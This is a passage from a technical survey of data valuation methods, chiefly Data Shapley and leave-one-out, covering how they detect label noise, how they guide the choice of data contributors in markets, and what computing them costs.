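The results also conflict on Beta Shapley. It beat Data Shapley in Kwon and Zou's tests, tied with it in Wibiral and colleagues', and lost to it on seven of nine datasets in Schoch and colleagues' tests with logistic regression. Schoch and colleagues used the parameters that Kwon and Zou recommend, but their tests had more noise, kept the classes unbalanced, and scored the whole ranking, any of which could explain the reversal. There is good evidence that counting small groups works better than counting only the full group, but not that any particular set of weights is best.

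Using logistic regression does not make LOO reliable. LOO did reasonably well with it on the flower data in 2019, but was no better than chance in two other studies that used it, one by Kwon and Zou and one by Jiang and colleagues.

In the most recent tests, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Losing is for Cherishing*, flipped 20% of the labels in sets of 1,000 images. Data Shapley was good at finding the wrong labels in Fashion-MNIST with a simple network, but much less so in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with the larger ResNet-18. They also tried a shortcut that makes a trained model "unlearn" groups of examples, which avoids retraining it without them. The shortcut was worse at finding wrong labels. They suggest that making a trained model forget a wrong label changes its performance less than training a new model on that label does. They did not test LOO, but it has a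 similar weakness because it also starts from the full training set.

### Wrong labels that do little harm

All these tests assume that a mislabelled example should have a low value. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) questions this by treating finding wrong labels and finding the examples whose correction most improves the model as separate tasks. In experiments with 5% of the labels flipped, an example's disagreement with its neighbours was the best sign that its label was wrong, but many of the examples found this way barely affected accuracy. A valuation based on the classifier's yes-or-no decisions found fewer of the flipped labels, but correcting the examples it picked improved the model considerably.

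A mislabelled record may be harmless if it sits among a thousand correct ones, and a misleading record near the boundary between two diagnoses may do harm even though its label is correct. A LOO value of zero for a mislabelled record can therefore be an accurate measure of the effect of removing it now, but it is a poor guide for checking labels or judging how careful a supplier was.

LOO's low detection scores matter less for payment than they seem to, because a buyer who pays for performance need not penalize wrong labels that don't reduce it. But LOO also gives most of the clean examples a value of zero, which is a problem for payment.

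### Contributors with different noise rates

A hospital with a 10% label error rate still labels 90% of its records correctly. Its value combines the benefit of those records with the harm from the mislabeled ones, unlike the value of a single mislabeled example.

Most experiments of this kind come from federated learning, in which each client trains on its own data and sends a central server only the changes to a shared model. In *GTG-Shapley*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) divided a set of handwritten digits among ten clients. They flipped none of the labels for the first two clients, 5% for the next two, and 10%, 15% and 20% for the remaining three pairs. They calculated exact Shapley values by retraining on every combination of clients, then judged faster estimation methods by their speed and their distance from the exact values. They did not measure how well any method ranked the clients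 by noise, and they did not test LOO.

Their design may also mix up the effects of label noise and dataset size. They describe the datasets as equal in size but say they took them from an earlier test in which the last two clients had three times as much data as the first two. If the sizes were unchanged, the clients with 20% wrong labels had 2.4 times as many correct labels as the clients with no wrong labels, which could explain a higher value for the noisiest clients.

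Shyn, Kim and Kim (2021), in *FedCCEA*, used both rules as baselines for their own method. Four of the 20 clients had wrong labels on 40% of their samples. Shyn and colleagues argue that neither rule is precise enough when data are noisy or differ greatly between clients. But they set all negative values to zero before comparing the methods, so a client that harms the model looks the same as one that adds nothing.

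Ma and colleagues divided each of two datasets, 60,000 clothing images and 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, into 100 equal subsets and flipped labels in ten of the subsets. Shapley values computed by retraining again identified the bad data better than values from the team's unlearning shortcut. The setup resembles a market with ten bad suppliers, but the experiment again did not include leave-one-out, and the data had only two levels of quality.

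Experiments thus leave the comparison at graded noise levels largely open, but some of the answer follows from the formulas. Suppose hospitals i and j have equally many records of the same kind of patient, and i has fewer random errors. Adding i to any group should then give at least as good a model, on average, as adding j. If T is the group of all the other hospitals,

LOOᵢ − LOOⱼ = v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}).

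The difference between their Shapley values averages the same comparison over groups of every size, from the empty group up to T. Both rules should therefore rank equally large hospitals by their noise rates, but the rules differ in how far apart they put the hospitals' values.

A simple model gives an idea of the distances. Suppose the labels are yes or no, and hospital i has mᵢ records, of which a share pᵢ have randomly flipped labels. Each wrong label cancels out a right one, which leaves the signal of mᵢ(1 − 2pᵢ) clean records. If a single record carries little information and the learning algorithm weights all records equally, a group S is worth about as much as

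E(S) = [Σ mᵢ(1 − 2pᵢ)]² / Σ mᵢ

clean records, where both sums run over the hospitals in S. Take ten hospitals with m records each and the noise rates that Liu and colleagues used, and let the score be 40 × E/(E + m) points. One clean hospital alone then scores 20 points, and no amount of data can score more than 40.

A hospital with 20% wrong labels scores 10.6 points alone, 9.4 less than a clean one. In the full pool, the clean hospital has a LOO value of 0.80 points and the noisy one 0.24. LOO ranks them correctly, but the gap is only 0.56 points, or fewer than six cases in a validation set of 1,000. The gap between their Shapley values is about 2.7 points, nearly five times as large. With more hospitals, the LOO gap would shrink further.

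Small random errors in the scores can change the order of a LOO ranking that is correct in principle. Rankings of single examples have the same weakness, but it is milder for hospitals because removing a whole hospital changes the score more than removing one record does.

### Small clean datasets and large noisy ones

In the same model, a hospital with m records, a fraction p of them mislabeled, has data worth m(1 − 2p)² clean records on its own, so more records can make up for wrong labels. With 20% wrong labels, each record is worth 0.36 of a clean one, and it takes about 2,800 to match 1,000 clean records. With 40% wrong labels, it takes 25,000.

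A noisy record is worth fewer clean ones when added to a large pool of clean data. Each record in a small noisy batch adds only as much as 1 − 4p clean records, or 0.2 if 20% of the labels are wrong, so it takes 5,000 noisy records to match 1,000 clean ones. If more than 25% are wrong, the batch lowers the score, although on its own it would still be better than no data. Its LOO value is then negative, while its Shapley value may be positive, as with hospital C in the three-hospital example.

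The two rules can therefore rank a large noisy contributor and a small clean one differently. Suppose one hospital has 4,000 records with 20% wrong labels, another has 1,000 clean records, and 20 more hospitals have 1,000 clean records each. The large hospital raises the score more than the small one when added to a group of eight or fewer of those 20, including none, and the small one raises it more when added to a larger group. Data Shapley ranks the large hospital first because the differences are much bigger in small groups. LOO ranks the small one first, but with the score function above the margin is less than a hundredth of a point, too small to measure on any real validation set.

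These thresholds depend on the learning algorithm giving every record equal weight. Algorithms that give less weight to suspicious labels would tolerate more noise. Many tasks with more than two classes would also tolerate more, because random errors are spread over several wrong labels and rarely outnumber the correct one.

### Wrong labels or different patients

A low value alone is not enough to identify its cause. The Nottingham centre had a negative value for colon cancer, and Ghorbani and Zou suspected that this was because its patients were unusual, since healthy and diagnosed people there did not differ significantly in age.

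This evidence is weak because the 22 centres averaged about 145 people each, and a test on so few people can easily miss a difference that is obvious among thousands. Ghorbani and Zou also did not recheck the diagnoses, so some labels may be wrong.

Other experiments in the same paper show more clearly that correctly labelled examples can have negative values. Ghorbani and Zou trained a classifier to recognise gender from photographs in which only 21% of the people were women and 5% were black. They scored it on a second set balanced by sex and skin colour. Every training image with a negative value showed a man, and the most valuable fifth showed women. The men's images were correctly labelled, but there were too many of them for the new task. Accuracy rose from 84.1% to 91.5% after they dropped the images with negative values and gave more weight to the most valuable ones.

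LOO also has trouble when the training data and the data to be classified come from different collections. Wu and colleagues valued 1,000 handwritten digits from one collection by how much they helped to classify digits from another, then kept only those with positive values. Accuracy rose from 31.7% to 44.9% with Data Shapley but fell to 29.4% with LOO.

An analyst can separate the two causes, at least partly, by changing the validation set. If a hospital's patients are unusual but its diagnoses are right, its records should have a high value when the validation set contains similar patients. If the diagnoses are wrong, the value should stay low even with that validation set. The test needs independently checked diagnoses for some of that hospital's patients, because validation labels with the same errors would make the bad records look good.

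If a low value comes from wrong labels, that is a reason to correct them or pay less for the data. But unusual patients can also have low values, and they may be exactly the ones the buyer lacks. Their low value then means that the validation set leaves them out.

### Systematic and shared errors

Nearly all the tests above flip labels at random, but real errors tend to follow a pattern. For example, a clinic may always confuse the same two diseases, or an outdated code may put every case of one condition in the wrong category. Random errors are spread thinly across all patients, so clean records outweigh them. Systematic errors are concentrated in one kind of patient, where only other records of that kind can outweigh them.

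If a single hospital supplies all such patients and gets every diagnosis wrong, no other hospital's data hides the damage. Leaving that hospital out raises the score, so its LOO value is clearly negative, and so is its Shapley value. LOO works better in this case than one would expect from the tests with random noise.

Leave-one-out (LOO) fails when several contributors make the same mistake. Suppose the five records from the start of this section come from five different hospitals, and four of them have the same wrong diagnosis. The classifier's accuracy on such patients falls from 50% to 0%. Removing any one record changes nothing, because the wrong records are still in the majority, so all five LOO values are zero. The Shapley value is 20 points for the correct record and −17.5 for each wrong one.

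So LOO can miss shared harm just as it misses shared benefit when two hospitals hold the same clean data. An analyst who suspects that several contributors' errors have a common cause, such as the same software or outside laboratory, can remove those contributors together and measure the change. This takes only one more training run, but the analyst has to know which contributors to group.

There is little evidence on real label errors, and it is less encouraging than the results for flipped labels. Kwon and Zou tested their rules on the ten most often confused pairs of classes in the test images of CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. An earlier study had estimated that 5.85% of the test images were mislabelled. The best rule, Beta(16, 1), had an average F1 of 0.225, about half its score on random flips. On the three pairs with the most errors, all pairs of trees such as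 willows and maples, it scored 0.307. A method designed to find label errors from a classifier's uncertainty scored 0.273. If a photograph of a willow looks like a maple, a wrong label on it barely conflicts with the surrounding data, so a rule that relies on such conflicts is less likely to detect the error.

Ghorbani and Zou came closer to a real purchase of cheap data. They collected 1,155 pictures of seven kinds of skin lesion through an image search, expecting many to be mislabelled, irrelevant or of poor quality, and tested the classifier on images that specialists had taken and labelled. Dropping the pictures with negative Shapley values and reweighting the others raised accuracy from 29.6% to 37.8%. This shows that the values can be useful when the errors are not artificial, but the experiment did not separate the effect of wrong labels from that of the other faults, and it did not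 include LOO.

Data Shapley and leave-one-out may both fail to detect deliberate label errors on inputs that the validation set does not contain. Wu and colleagues studied watermarks, which are odd images with chosen labels that a model's owner adds to the training data to recognise copies of the model later. Watermarks made up 10% of the 10,000 training images. Averaged over the validation set, the values of watermarks and ordinary images were hard to tell apart, because both kinds of image had low values for some validation cases. Wu and colleagues told them apart better by using each image's highest value for any single validation case, because an ordinary image usually helps to classify at least one digit, while a watermark helps with none.

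## Choosing which contributors to buy from

Dividing the credit for a finished model assumes the contributors have already been chosen, but a buyer with a limited budget has to choose them. The usual goal is to find the group S of k contributors with the highest score, v(S). If contributors charge different prices, the buyer may instead look for the group with the largest difference between the monetary value of its score and the total price its members charge.

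A contributor with a high Shapley value can still be a poor purchase. Hospitals A and B in the three-hospital example each have a Shapley value of 14.33 points. Suppose each charges a price that the buyer considers equal to 5 points of accuracy. Buying only A gives a net gain of 30 − 5 = 25 points, while buying both gives 32 − 10 = 22. B's Shapley value is nearly three times its price, but B adds only 2 points once the buyer has A. The survey *Data Pricing in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) notes the same problem in data markets generally, where sellers' datasets may overlap and a buyer with a limited budget may not want many similar records.

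### Taking the highest values

The usual shortcut is to value every contributor and buy from the k with the highest values. As Wang, Yang and colleagues explain in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024), this picks the group with the largest sum of values, so it works only if that sum indicates which group scores best.

Selecting contributors by estimated Shapley value sometimes works better than selecting them at random. *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure* (2025) compared the two methods on noisy data. A buyer who committed to a random subset missed the target accuracy of 69.6% within 100 rounds unless the subset contained nearly all the data. Selecting by estimated Shapley value reached the target with as little as 10% of the data. But the buyer first had to use everyone's data to estimate the values, which took about 25 rounds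 when keeping 60% of the data.

Wang and colleagues got less favourable results when they compared the subsets that Data Shapley picked with 50,000 random subsets of each size, drawn from several datasets. On the original data, Data Shapley's picks were about as good as an average random subset, sometimes worse, and well below the best random one. After they flipped many of the labels, its picks matched or beat the best random subset. They scored every subset on the validation set they had used to calculate the values, so a mismatch between validation and test data cannot explain the poor results on the original data.

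### Three clients with equal values

An example from Wang and colleagues shows how the shortcut can fail even with exact values. Three clients hold data for one model. The validation set contains three kinds of case in equal numbers, and the score is the share of cases the model gets right. In the "separate" version, each client has data on a different kind. In the "overlapping" version, clients 1 and 2 hold the same data, which covers two of the kinds, and client 3 has data on the third.

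| Group | Separate | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |

All three Shapley values are 1/3 in both versions. In the overlapping version, client 3 always adds 1/3, while clients 1 and 2 each add 2/3 if they join before the other and nothing if they join after. A buyer who can afford two clients should avoid buying both 1 and 2, but can't tell this from the Shapley values. Because the values are tied, the shortcut amounts to picking a pair at random.

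The LOO values in the overlapping version are 0, 0 and 1/3. They show that client 3 is irreplaceable, and a buyer who takes the two clients with the highest values, breaking the tie either way, gets a perfect score. But a buyer who drops both clients with a value of zero keeps only client 3 and scores 1/3. A buyer who can afford only one client would also choose client 3, although either of the others alone scores twice as much. Dropping one client at a time and recalculating avoids the mistake of dropping both, because client 2's LOO value rises from 0 to 2/3 once client 1 is dropped.

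### Why the values alone are not enough

Wang and colleagues prove that the problem is general. They consider a test that receives only the Shapley values and must judge which of two groups, S₁ or S₂, scores higher. Its true-negative rate is the probability of a correct answer when S₁ is at least as good, and its true-positive rate is the probability of a correct answer when S₂ is better. Both rates are for the score function on which the test does worst. For every such test,

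true-negative rate + true-positive rate ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so by this measure no test beats guessing.

This is because n contributors form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups, each with its own score, but have only n Shapley values, so many score functions give the same Shapley values. One such function becomes another if we pick a set T of two or more contributors and add a fixed amount to the score of every group that contains exactly one of them. In any joining order, the first member of T to arrive then adds that much more to the score, and the second adds that much less. Each member is as likely to arrive first as second, so the changes cancel and the Shapley values stay the same. Adding 1/3 to the score of every group that contains exactly one of clients 1 and 2 turns the separate version of the example into the overlapping one.

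A suitable T and a large enough amount can put either of two groups ahead, as long as neither group is empty or contains everyone. The theorem holds only for three or more contributors, because with two, the difference between their Shapley values equals the difference between their separate scores. Wang and colleagues extend the result to LOO and the Banzhaf value.

The theorem describes the worst case over all possible score functions, including ones with scores far above 100%. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* objects that real score functions are not arbitrary, because they come from particular models and datasets. The objection is fair, and the theorem does not imply that Data Shapley picks no better than chance on ordinary data. But the scores in the three-client example are ordinary, and suppliers with duplicate data are fairly common.

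The theorem also assumes that the buyer sees only the values. An analyst who calculates exact Shapley values by retraining has already scored every group and can look up the best one. The theorem matters more when a marketplace publishes only the values, or when an analyst gets them from a formula without scoring the groups.

### When the highest values are the right choice

Suppose that k contributors are clean and the rest are bad, and that replacing a bad contributor with a clean one never lowers the score, whoever else is in the group. Wang and colleagues prove that the k contributors with the highest Shapley values then form the best group of k. The difference between two contributors' Shapley values is an average of the effects of swapping one for the other, so clean contributors rank at least as high as bad ones. Any other group of k can be turned into the clean group through swaps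 that never lower the score, so none scores higher.

Hospital C fits this condition. Replacing it with A raises the score from 10 to 30 when nobody else is in the group, and from 28 to 32 when B is also in the group. So C is rightly ranked last even though its value is positive, and the best pair is A and B. The theorem supports only the ranking, and only for a group of exactly k contributors, so the buyer needs to know how many contributors are clean.

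LOO also ranks clean contributors at least as high as bad ones under this condition, but its ties are less informative. If a clean and a bad contributor have equal Shapley values, swapping them makes no difference in any group, so the buyer can take either. Equal LOO values mean only that swapping them makes no difference when everyone else is present. A wrong record that the correct ones outvote can therefore tie with a correct record, and the buyer may pick the wrong one.

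The condition is plausible for single records but less plausible for whole hospitals. A large hospital with some wrong labels can improve a small pool more than a small hospital with correct labels would, and a hospital with many errors may still have the only records of a rare disease.

Wang and colleagues also describe a class of score functions for which the shortcut works at every group size. They call them monotonically transformed modular functions:

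v(S) = f(w₀ + Σ wᵢ),

where the sum runs over the members of S and f never decreases. Each contributor has a fixed number of points, wᵢ, and the group's total determines its score. The curve f may flatten out, so returns can diminish, but a contributor with more points is never a worse choice than one with fewer, whoever else is in the group. The overlapping clients break this rule, because client 2 is better than client 3 alone but worse as a partner for client 1.

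The three hospitals' score doesn't have this form either. C's points would have to be positive, because C alone scores higher than no data, and also negative, because adding C to A lowers the score. Yet taking the hospitals with the highest Shapley values still gives the best group of every size, so the shortcut can work even when the score has a different form.

One model that does fit is a kernel classifier, which predicts by a weighted vote of the training examples, giving more weight to those similar to the new case. For a single validation case, each training example adds a fixed amount for or against the right answer, and the prediction is correct if the total is high enough. But accuracy is an average over many validation cases, and it need not have this form, because a training example may help with one kind of patient and not with another.

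Wang and colleagues suggest predicting whether the shortcut will work on a given dataset by fitting a function of this form to the group scores already collected while estimating the Shapley values. They tested this on 200 versions of each dataset, with between 0 and 50% of the labels flipped. The better the fit, the closer Data Shapley's picks came to the best subset found. A poor fit was less informative because the results then varied widely. They also caution against comparing fits across different kinds of data.

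### How much overlap can cost

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, give a guarantee for scores that never fall as the group grows and have diminishing returns. With the baseline set to zero, let

c = 1 − the smallest ratio, over all contributors, of LOOᵢ to v({i}).

This number, the curvature c, is 0 if everyone adds as much to the full group as they achieve alone, and 1 if someone adds nothing to it. Chi and colleagues prove that the k contributors with the highest values, under any semivalue, score at least (1 − c)² times as much as the best group of k. This guaranteed minimum is a quarter of the best score if the smallest ratio is one half, and zero if one contributor duplicates another.

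LOO has a better guarantee, 1 − c. Under diminishing returns, a group scores at least the sum of its members' LOO values. The k highest LOO values add up to at least as much as the LOO values of the best group of k, and those add up to at least 1 − c times that group's score. This guarantee covers the worst case, so it is a poor guide to typical performance.

Chi and colleagues compared existing methods with the best possible order of selection on eight datasets, judging each by its average accuracy over all group sizes. Finding the best order requires scoring every group, which is feasible only for small training sets. The best existing method on each dataset fell short by between 8.4% and 23.8%. Data Shapley was the best existing method on three datasets, Beta Shapley on two, random selection on one and LOO on none. The gaps between methods shrank with larger purchases. With 500 examples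 selected, Data Shapley's average accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 82.8% for the team's own method, which is designed to select training examples that together resemble as many validation cases as possible.

### Cluster-size bias

Data Shapley can do worse than random selection because it gives low values to every member of a large group of similar examples, including the one the buyer needs. Brajovic and colleagues call this cluster-size bias. In their cluster model, an example's Shapley value is the gain from its cluster divided by the cluster's size.

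Their eight examples are in clusters of 3, 2, 2 and 1. A buyer who keeps the five with the highest Shapley values gets the single example and both pairs, but nothing from the cluster of three. Those five score 3u, whereas four examples, one from each cluster, would score 4u. Five examples chosen at random would score 3.4u on average. LOO gives every example except the single one a value of zero, so the top five by LOO, with ties broken at random, would average 3.7u. The Banzhaf value divides u by 2 to the power of the cluster size minus one, which penalises large clusters more heavily than Shapley does but ranks the examples in the same order.

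The bias also seems to appear in real data. Brajovic and colleagues removed examples from CIFAR-10 in order of Banzhaf value, lowest first, using one set of estimates from 1,000 trained models and another from 10,000. Both sets beat random removal until about half the data was gone. After that, the estimates from 10,000 models did far worse than random removal, while those from 1,000 stayed slightly better. If estimation error were the main problem, using more models should have helped.

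### Separate values for each validation case

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* proposes a remedy called NASH, which keeps a separate Shapley value for each validation case instead of averaging them into one number. To rate a candidate group, NASH adds up the members' values on each case, applies a curve such as 1 − e^(−λx) to each total x, and sums the results. The constant λ sets how quickly the curve flattens. Because the curve flattens, extra value raises the rating less on a case the group already handles well than on one it handles poorly.

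This solves the three-client example. In the overlapping version, clients 1 and 2 each have a value of 1/2 on two kinds of case and 0 on the third, where client 3 has a value of 1. With λ = 2 and one case of each kind, clients 1 and 2 together have totals of 1, 1 and 0 and a rating of 1.73. Clients 1 and 3 have totals of 1/2, 1/2 and 1 and a rating of 2.13, so NASH ranks them higher, as it would for any positive λ. Without the curve, the method would simply add up the totals, as the original shortcut does, and every pair would have the same rating.

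NASH needs no extra training runs, since every run already shows which validation cases the model gets right. It builds the group one example at a time, always adding the one that raises the rating most. Choosing 10,000 of 20,000 examples with 5,000 validation cases took about 53 seconds once the values were available.

The theory behind NASH assumes that a training example never helps with a given case when added to one group and harms it when added to another. In a check on one dataset, each training example violated this assumption in at most 0.16% of the sampled additions. This low rate is weaker evidence for the assumption than it seems, because adding one example usually leaves the prediction unchanged.

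The main experiments used logistic regressions with 200 training examples and 2,000 validation cases, and two language models, BERT and Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on up to 8,530 examples. NASH beat Data Shapley and random selection at every selection size in the main tests on unaltered data, and generally did so in further tests. It still beat Data Shapley when up to 30% of the labels were wrong. LOO and similar rules that emphasise large groups did worse than Shapley even when used with NASH, so the curve does not make up for uninformative values.

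Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization (CDVM), a related method by Brajovic and colleagues, limits how much credit a group of training examples can get for any one validation case. It estimates each training example's effect on each validation case from 5,000 models, each trained on a random 3% of the data. An optimisation program then picks the group with the highest total effect after subtracting a penalty for any excess above the limit. They tested CDVM on six datasets of 1,000 training examples, keeping between 5% and 30% of the data, with 25 repetitions. It was the most accurate method in 24 of the 36 combinations of dataset and share of data kept, and in 28 after tuning for each dataset. With only 5% of the examples left, the accuracies were as follows.

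| Dataset | CDVM | Highest Banzhaf values | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 70.2% | 59.1% | 65.5% |
| BBC | 93.3% | 80.1% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.1% | 33.2% | 31.5% |
| IMDB | 78.2% | 67.8% | 67.5% |
| Nomao | 83.3% | 66.4% | 78.9% |
| Pol | 75.2% | 55.7% | 66.8% |

The Banzhaf shortcut was worse than random selection on four of the six datasets. The comparison did not include Data Shapley or LOO. Removing the limit from CDVM while keeping the same estimates severely reduced accuracy, so CDVM's gain came from how it chose groups, not from better estimates.

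### Greedy selection

A buyer with only a few suppliers can choose among them without computing values. Greedy selection starts with the contributor that scores highest alone, tests each of the others alongside it, adds the one that raises the score most, and repeats. In the overlapping three-client example, it picks client 1 or 2 and then client 3. In the hospital example, it picks A or B, then the other one, and stops because adding C would lower the score.

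Picking 3 contributors out of 10 this way takes 10 + 9 + 8 = 27 training runs. LOO values would take 11, but they don't measure how well the chosen three would work together. Scoring every possible group of three would take 120 runs, and exact Shapley values would take 1,023. Picking 100 contributors out of 1,000 greedily would take 95,050 runs, so retraining at every step suits a few large suppliers better than thousands of individual records. NASH can use greedy selection on that scale because it adds up existing values instead of training new models.

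George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score for a group of the same size, provided that the score never falls as the group grows and returns diminish. Unlike the guarantee for taking the highest values, this guarantee does not vanish when contributors duplicate one another.

Greedy selection can still miss the best group. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of patient. Hospital Y covers five of them, Z covers the other five, and X covers three of Y's and three of Z's. Greedy selection takes X first, because it covers six, and then adds Y or Z to reach eight. Buying from Y and Z would have covered all ten. The best single hospital is not in the best pair, so no fixed ranking can give the best choice for both one hospital and two. Brajovic and colleagues saw something similar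 in one test, where they chose separate sets for keeping 5%, 10% and 15% of the data. Each set did best at the size they chose it for, and accuracy dropped sharply when they kept more or less data. In their wider tests, though, the larger sets contained most of the smaller ones.

Complements are harder for greedy selection. A buyer who stops when no single purchase is worth its price will buy neither the scans nor the matching diagnoses, since each is useless alone.

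Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris (2020), in *Try Before You Buy*, adapt greedy selection to markets where sellers set their own prices. They surveyed more than 75 data marketplaces and found that buyers in almost all of them had to decide from a description, a price and sometimes an outdated sample. These buyers cannot calculate Shapley or LOO values before paying. To address this, they propose that the marketplace run the buyer's algorithm on the data in a closed environment and report only the accuracy.

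At each step, the buyer asks how accurate the model would be with each remaining dataset added to those it already owns. It picks the dataset with the highest value minus price, where value is how much money the resulting accuracy is worth to the buyer. Because some datasets are worth more together than separately, the buyer can accept a temporary loss of up to a fraction λ of the value it could still gain. It stops when the best remaining dataset would cause a loss above this limit.

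A faster version scores each dataset by the accuracy of a model trained on it alone, which takes only ten trial runs for ten sellers. But these scores don't show which datasets overlap. After buying from client 1 in the overlapping example, a buyer using them would choose client 2, who scores 2/3 alone, over client 3, who scores 1/3.

Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris tested their approach in simulations and on data for predicting taxi demand. Its profit was close to the best possible when returns diminished, but fell further short when returns grew. It also beat buying by volume or price alone, most of all when sellers' prices were only weakly related to how useful their data was to the buyer.

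## The cost of estimating values by retraining

Each score v(S) takes one training run. With n contributors, leave-one-out needs n + 1 runs, one on all the data and one for each contributor with that contributor's data left out. Exact Shapley values need 2ⁿ − 1 runs, one for every non-empty group of contributors.

| Contributors | Runs for LOO | Runs for exact Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
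| 8 | 9 | 255 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,575 |
| 22 | 23 | 4,194,303 |

If each training run takes one minute, computing exact Data Shapley values takes 17 hours for ten contributors and two years for 20, unless the analyst spreads the runs over many machines. Computing leave-one-out values for 20 contributors takes 21 minutes.

The number of training runs therefore depends on what counts as one contributor. An analyst can value ten firms exactly, even if each supplies 100,000 records. Valuing those million records individually is infeasible because the number of possible combinations has more than 300,000 digits, and even LOO would need 1,000,001 runs. Ghorbani and Zou made a set of 60,000 hospital patients manageable by sorting them into 146 groups by gender, race and age and valuing each group as one contributor.

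Valuing single examples and adding up the results for each firm can give different answers from valuing the firms directly. Garrido-Lucero, Heymann and colleagues (2023), in *DU-Shapley*, give a small case with two kinds of example, x and y. The score is 1 if the data contains both kinds and 0 otherwise. The first firm supplies one x, the second supplies one y, and the third supplies two identical ys. The firms' Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Adding up the values of single examples instead gives 3/4, 1/12 and 1/6, so the third firm gets twice as much as the second even though its extra copy doesn't raise the score.

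### Permutation sampling

With too many contributors for an exact calculation, the usual method is permutation sampling, which averages over a random sample of joining orders:

1. Put the contributors in a random order.
2. Train on the first contributor's data, then on the first two contributors' data, and so on, recording each score.
3. Credit each contributor with the change in score when its data joins.
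4. Repeat with new orders, and average each contributor's credits.

The averages are correct in expectation. With m orders, the method needs at most m(n − 1) + 1 training runs, because every order ends with the same full group.

Suppose an analyst samples two of the six orders for the three hospitals: A, C, B and C, B, A. The estimates are 16.5 for A, 10.5 for B and 4 for C, while the true values are 14.33, 14.33 and 2.33. The estimates still add up to 31, as they would for any sample of orders, so the total cannot be used to detect errors in the individual values. Sampled values also satisfy the symmetry axiom only approximately, so A and B get different estimates although they are interchangeable. In experiments, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*, found that identical training examples also got different estimated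 values.

### How many orders are enough

Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate a number of orders that is always sufficient:

m ≥ r² × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Here ε is the largest acceptable error, δ is the acceptable probability of exceeding it, and r is the difference between the largest and smallest possible marginal contributions.

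With ten contributors and accuracy measured from 0 to 1, marginal contributions can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so r is 2. To have 95% confidence that all ten errors are at most 0.01, the analyst can allow each contributor a δ of 0.05/10 = 0.005. The formula gives 4 × 5.99/0.0002, or about 120,000 orders. If no scores are reused, this requires over a million training runs, whereas computing the exact values requires 1,023.

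*Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) gives a shorter formula for accuracy that sets r to 1. This is correct only if adding data never lowers accuracy. Otherwise, the formula gives a quarter of the orders needed for the guarantee.

For a fixed error, the required number of orders grows only with the logarithm of the number of contributors, n. With 1,000 contributors, an error of 0.01 requires about 212,000 orders. But that error is too large to be useful, because 1,000 values that add up to at most 1 average at most 0.001. Reducing the error to 0.0001 takes 10,000 times as many orders, or about two billion. Tamine and colleagues' asymptotic analysis leads to a similar requirement. A contributor's value typically shrinks like log n / n, so the error has to shrink faster to become small relative to the value.

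In practice, far fewer orders are enough because the formula allows for marginal contributions that swing between −1 and 1. Real ones vary much less. For hospital A alone, with an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the required number depends heavily on what the analyst knows:

| Information used | Orders |
|---|---|
| Possible range, −100 to 100 points | 74,000 |
| Actual range, 2 to 30 points | 1,450 |
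| Actual variance, with Chebyshev's inequality | 3,040 |
| Actual variance, with a normal approximation | 585 |

By Chebyshev's inequality, m ≥ σ²/(δε²) random orders are enough to estimate a value to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where σ² is the variance of the marginal contributions. The normal approximation needs the fewest orders but doesn't guarantee this accuracy, because, as Maleki and colleagues point out, its error is unknown for a finite number of orders.

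An analyst does not know the range or variance in advance and has to estimate them from the first orders. The results can still be imprecise after many orders. Wu and colleagues valued clothing images 50 times with a naive Bayes classifier, using 1,000 orders each time. For the 20 images they show, the estimates varied so much relative to the values that they considered the estimates unsuitable for a data market.

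### Truncated Monte Carlo

Late in a joining order, the model has often nearly reached its final score, so the remaining training runs add little information. Ghorbani and Zou's truncated Monte Carlo method skips them. The analyst first trains on everyone's data to get v(N), then goes through each random order as before. Once the current score is within a set tolerance of v(N), the analyst stops training and records zero for each remaining contributor in that order.

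Ghorbani and Zou base the tolerance on the noise in the validation score. They resample the validation cases with replacement and measure how much the same model's score varies. For a model with 80% accuracy on 1,000 cases, the standard deviation of the score is about 1.3 percentage points.

Stopping early introduces a bias that sampling more orders does not remove. With a tolerance of 2 points, any order of the three hospitals that starts with A or B stops after the first run, because A or B alone scores 30 and the full group scores 31. Averaged over all six orders, A and B get 13.5 each and C gets 3.33. C's value rises by one point because truncation keeps the 10 points it adds when it comes first and drops all the harm it does in the other four orders. The sum of the three values falls from 31 to 30.33.

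Ghorbani and Zou found correlations of 0.984 to 0.995 between the truncated estimates and the exact values for logistic regressions on 4 to 14 synthetic examples, few enough to calculate exact values. They also tried stopping at a fixed point in each order, on synthetic datasets of 100 and 1,000 examples. Keeping only the first quarter of each order saved three quarters of the training runs but noticeably changed the ranking, giving a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the estimates from complete orders.

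### Caching and stratified sampling

The simplest way to reduce retraining is to store every score and reuse it when the same group comes up again. With ten contributors, 100 random orders produce 1,000 groups, of which only about 480 are different. Caching therefore roughly halves the number of training runs, and the total can't exceed 1,023 however many orders are used. With 1,000 contributors, repeats are rare except at the very beginning and end of the orders. If training is partly random, caching also repeats the effect of one lucky or unlucky run every time its group comes up.

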